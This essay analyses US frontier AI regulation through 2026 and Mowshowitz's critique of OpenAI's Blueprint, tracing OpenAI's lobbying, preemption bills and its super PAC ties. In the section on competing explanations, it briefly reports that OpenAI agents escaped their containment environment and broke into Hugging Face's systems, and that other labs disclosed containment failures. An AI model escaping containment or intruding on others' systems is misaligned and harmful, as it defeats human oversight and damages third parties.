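In December 2026 the binding rules on frontier safety are still state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. Its main requirements are published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, the size Mowshowitz dismissed. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

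Federal testing is officially voluntary. Charlie Bullock writes in Lawfare that an executive order of June 2026 set up an NSA-led program to test frontier models for offensive cyber capabilities before release. The program is quite close to the pathway in the Blueprint, except that companies get no exemption from state law for joining.

It is still unclear how voluntary the testing is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government's actions matched what Mowshowitz had written days earlier, that the executive branch would act without specific authority if it was alarmed enough. The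 episode also somewhat supports his worry about selective enforcement, because no statute defined the test that Anthropic's models had failed.

Congress has tried repeatedly to preempt the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for preemption as part of what Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* calls a light-touch approach.

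The most serious attempt came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to an announcement carried by Capitol Releases.

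The FRONTIER Act would meet several of Mowshowitz's concerns. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules on transparency, reporting and independent verification. State attorneys general could also enforce most of the duties, which would help if federal officials failed to act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power missing from OpenAI's framework. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. A developer that violated an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

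The bill would preempt state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, which is close to what Mowshowitz said he could accept. It is unclear whether existing laws would be preempted too. According to the summary, states could not impose "new" obligations, but it also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation had given the Blueprint a friendly review, but its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

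None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again under the Democrats, who won control in November. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were already debating how to set rules for AI quickly. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the party's next Senate leader asking for a "day-one plan" that included third-party evaluation of AI models (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, but he did not mention preemption.

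## Whether the Blueprint's tone shows what OpenAI wants

In January 2025, Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI wanted "no enforced constraints on their behavior." He said he based this less on the Blueprint's details than on its rhetoric and presentation, "combined with the broader goals." By September 2026, however, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules.

Mowshowitz began his post with a message in which OpenAI's chief information security officer called AI "the ultimate race" and said OpenAI and the Western world must win it. He thought a film villain who talked like that would be too obvious. He found Lehane's foreword to the Blueprint about the most condescending he could remember. By page 7 he was furious and felt physically ill, which he says almost never happens, although he reads documents all day.

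He seems to argue from this reaction that the first half of the Blueprint is sales talk in patriotic language, cruder than it had to be, and that the professionals who wrote it know how such language reads, so they must have chosen it. On this argument, a company willing to look this cynical in public is showing people what it is like, and they should believe it.

Mowshowitz calls the offending phrases "fnords," a word from *Illuminatus!*, a satirical conspiracy trilogy by Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson. In the novels, schools condition children to fear the word "fnord" without noticing that they have read it. Newspapers are full of the word, so adults find the news upsetting and don't know why. A person who can "see the fnords" has noticed the manipulation. Fnords work in the novels only because they are hidden, but Mowshowitz thought OpenAI wanted people to see its fnords and know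 that it was being "maximally cynical."

In March 2025, Mowshowitz gave this a better name, "vice signaling." A company that does the reverse of virtue signaling displays disreputable opinions, perhaps to attract allies who would like an unscrupulous partner. He suggested that OpenAI was trying to appeal to the Trump administration and to investors.

### Replies from readers, ARI and John Pressman

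One reader of the Blueprint asked Mowshowitz for an example of a fnord. The reader found the opening pages a bit grandstanding and thought they used the word "America" too often, but would have dismissed the tone as the way one talks to politicians.

Another commenter argued that the campaign to pause AI had failed with policymakers and the public because the AI safety community did not understand their language. The commenter said Mowshowitz's readers should therefore focus on the proposals and "aggressively down weight" their emotional reaction, because they were not the intended audience and language they liked would not have persuaded that audience. This argument can explain everything Mowshowitz felt without assuming anything about OpenAI's aims.

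Robusto, reviewing the Blueprint for ARI, also noticed the language and saw it as an attempt to "woo the incoming administration." He thought the document was "best understood as articulating a pivot." Two years earlier OpenAI had stressed the risks of frontier models and the importance of government oversight, and it dropped that message when power changed hands. This unflattering reading leads to a different prediction, that OpenAI will adapt again when power next shifts, so its tone in January 2025 is a poor guide to what it will ask for later. Robusto also said that many conservatives in Congress accepted basic safeguards for AI. If so, OpenAI went further than its audience required, which supports Mowshowitz's reading.

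John Pressman defended OpenAI's next set of proposals, which it sent to the White House in March 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Pressman admitted that some of it was embarrassing but argued that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there, so it was natural for OpenAI to give a nationalistic answer and ask for a free pass. The text supports his description of the answer as nationalistic, since Lehane opened it with a line from Trump's executive order about America's "global dominance." The defense fits the Blueprint less well, because OpenAI published that on its own initiative.

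Mowshowitz replied that he understood why OpenAI might think this was wise. He could also see why someone would say that the company did not believe its own rhetoric, and that holding the rhetoric against it would be mere spite. He disagreed, and repeated that when people tell you who they are, you should believe them.

That is a short answer to the most important objection. A fuller answer would be that a company's willingness to say whatever suits the people in power is worrying if it may someday have to choose between its profits and public safety. But this would show only that OpenAI was opportunistic, which is a weaker conclusion than his, because an opportunist may accept enforced constraints when the politics change.

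The stronger conclusion requires OpenAI's tone to track its later conduct more closely than it tracks its audience. Suppose a company that wants no constraints would write this way 90% of the time, and a company that would accept some, but is courting Trump, would do so 60% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before reading the Blueprint should then think it 60% likely that OpenAI wants no constraints. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the inference depends on what other companies would have written for the same readers.

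Mowshowitz had one good comparison in Anthropic's March 2025 response to the same White House request. He described it as a "least you can do" agenda with many thoughtful details, but complained that Anthropic had aggressively sidelined existential risk. So the audience influenced both companies, but it did not force OpenAI to write as it did.

His March post also complicates his argument. In it he praised OpenAI's technical work, including its published rules for how its models should behave, as thoughtful and transparent, and criticized the public relations and lobbying departments, along with Altman's public statements. If tone shows what a company is like, it isn't obvious why the lobbyists' tone should count for more than the researchers'. The best answer is that the lobbyists decide which laws OpenAI asks for, but then he has learned something about Lehane's department rather than about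 OpenAI as a whole, and that department may not always get its way.

### The March 2025 submission

On 13 March 2025 Lehane sent the White House OpenAI's suggestions for its AI Action Plan. He again proposed a voluntary partnership on testing, now with the Commerce Department in charge and a single "front door" to the federal government. Participating companies would get an easier path to government contracts and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047. Lehane justified this by citing the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, but that count included AI bills of every kind, and the preemption he described would have applied only to those on frontier model security.

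Much of the rest was about China. Lehane called DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, "state-controlled," and suggested requiring data centers in friendly countries to ban Chinese-made equipment and models that violated privacy or created security risks. Mowshowitz objected that DeepSeek publishes its models, so it cannot alter a copy someone else has downloaded or take data from it. On copyright, OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's legal position was defensible but called the warning "patently absurd."

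Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI wanted "exemption from all liability," which goes further than the text. Lehane asked for liability protections, and the word "including" leaves room for others besides preemption, but the only ones he described concern state law. Mowshowitz was more accurate when he said that OpenAI wanted relief from existing rules as well as proposed ones, since a footnote refers to "existing or prospective state laws." According to the same footnote, preemption would need an act of Congress, so the legal side was less incoherent than Mowshowitz suggested.

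In January OpenAI asked only for preemption, but two months later it also asked for liability protections. A reader who accepted Mowshowitz's view of the tone would have expected OpenAI to ask for more.

### OpenAI's record on state bills

The rest of 2025 also went largely as Mowshowitz would have predicted. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected. In August, while California was considering SB 53, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. This was much the same bargain as in the Blueprint, except that a state would give up its own rules. OpenAI already had a federal testing agreement,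 so it might have qualified at once.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that campaigned for SB 53, says OpenAI worked to weaken that law and SB 1047, and got New York's governor to water down the RAISE Act. He is hardly neutral, because OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that the California and New York laws largely reflected OpenAI's preferences, after substantial input from its lobbyists. Lehane said the governors had been "incredibly important." Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder engineered his decisions.

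Mowshowitz grew harsher, and called a later post in the same series *OpenAI #14: OpenAI Descends Into Paranoia*.

This record supports his conclusion about OpenAI in 2025 more than his method of judging by tone. OpenAI had asked for preemption on page 8 of the Blueprint, so a reader who skipped the foreword and ignored the tone could have predicted that the company would back a moratorium and lobby against strict state bills. The tone is useful evidence only if it predicted something that the proposals did not.

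Protection from liability is the best candidate for something OpenAI wanted but left unsaid, since the Blueprint does not discuss liability in connection with preemption. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Mowshowitz overstated what OpenAI asked for in March 2025, but he was right about the direction of its policy.

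By then, however, OpenAI's tone was milder. In April it published a document offering ideas such as public wealth funds and shorter workweeks as "a starting point for discussion." Fortune (2026) reported that critics called the document a cover for "regulatory nihilism." OpenAI was also supporting a liability shield that spring, so anyone who judged the company by its tone would have been too generous.

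OpenAI dropped its support for the liability bill within weeks and endorsed Illinois's SB 315 instead. Calvin had expected OpenAI to fight SB 315's requirement for outside audits. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had looked "reactive and haphazard," while its approach in Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset." In early June, OpenAI listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as common frameworks it wanted other states to follow.

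Lehane told Politico that the states were creating "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level." His claim is hard to reconcile with the Blueprint's voluntary program. It better describes what the company was saying in 2023.

OpenAI still wanted limits on what the states did. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) warned against "policy creep" and said states should leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. He also criticized a "performative or virtue signaling approach" to legislation.

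Lehane went much further on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation before it adjourned, and for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. He wanted companies to be required to monitor their models for misaligned behavior. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and the screening of gene synthesis orders. OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before.

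Some of these endorsements are better evidence than others. The California bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI backed them, so it gave up little by supporting them and could only influence the governor. It endorsed SB 315 while the Illinois legislature was still considering it, and that law will require annual audits of OpenAI. The federal rules OpenAI calls for could burden it the most, but only if Congress acts and OpenAI doesn't use the negotiations to weaken the bill.

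On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, a reason that does not appear in the Blueprint. Nobody enforces the proposed limits yet.

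### The super PAC and the condition Mowshowitz set

Mowshowitz's tone changed too. His June 2026 post on OpenAI's federal framework has none of the disgust of his earlier posts, and its last section is titled "Reasonableness Rising." But he would be fine with the framework only if it became OpenAI's real position, "including that of the PACs it supports," and if they stopped using "underhanded tactics especially false flags," meaning campaigns that hide who is behind them.

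He presumably had in mind Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. In 2025 the group and its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

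Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and a rival network spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores. The rival network favors tighter regulation and has money from Anthropic's chief executive. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes. That same month, OpenAI was recommending the RAISE Act as a model for the country, although its president had funded Leading the Future, which helped keep the law's sponsor out of Congress.

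OpenAI says the group is not its own. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had donated personally, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It also criticized astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

Transformer, however, reports that Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future, which OpenAI acknowledges. It also reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of his funders and said that "the corporate funders all have a say." Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company has funded either group. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, says this is hard to settle because a company can disown an executive's personal donation or take credit for it, whichever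 is convenient.

Days after OpenAI's post, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. This closely resembles the false flags Mowshowitz complained about. Whether it breaks his condition depends on whether OpenAI is linked to the group, which Mowshowitz assumed and OpenAI denies.

The other half of his condition looks better. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future came out in favor of the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores, though both kept supporting candidates who opposed strict regulation. On 1 October, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the group another $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction." He did not rule out giving more, and the group still had $34 million in late October.

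### Competing explanations for the change

OpenAI's own explanation is that AI got more dangerous. Lehane wrote in September that the company had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities." In a serious accident in July, OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI lists Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute among the organizations that disclosed serious containment failures that summer. The July accident helps explain the reconsideration Lehane described, but it can't explain OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 or the publication of its federal framework, which both happened before the accident.

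Lehane gave Politico a more tactical reason in May. He said Congress was deadlocked and states such as California would regulate whether OpenAI liked it or not, so the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would adopt. He added that government rules would give the public confidence in AI. This reasoning explains well why OpenAI wanted mild state laws to resemble each other, but less well why it supported audits, which neither California nor New York had required.

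A company could also want binding federal rules for selfish reasons. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* points out that developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. An unpredictable government review that delays release by several weeks is therefore very expensive. A law with fixed tests and deadlines might be cheaper for OpenAI than an informal system with neither.

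Pressure from inside the company probably mattered too. Employees had objected to the Illinois liability bill, and in May they pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. The June statement followed soon after. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and also credited staff with Brockman's retreat. If employees can change the company's policy, OpenAI is less of a single actor than Mowshowitz's argument assumes.

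The most cynical explanation is that OpenAI's aim never changed. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026), Stan argues that the constant is "who holds the pen." OpenAI proposed its own federal program in 2025, lobbied governors over their state bills, and now wants Congress to build on the resulting laws. This explanation fits the record very well, but it would also fit almost any endorsement, because a company can always be said to support a law in order to influence it. It also differs from Mowshowitz's conclusion in January 2025, because a company that wants to write the rules might be quite willing to have them enforced.

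OpenAI's response to a strict bill it did not write would help distinguish these explanations. Lehane promised in September to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed." The FRONTIER Act, which goes beyond what OpenAI had asked for, is one candidate. In July Lehane called Obernolte and Trahan's work "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support, but he did not endorse a bill.
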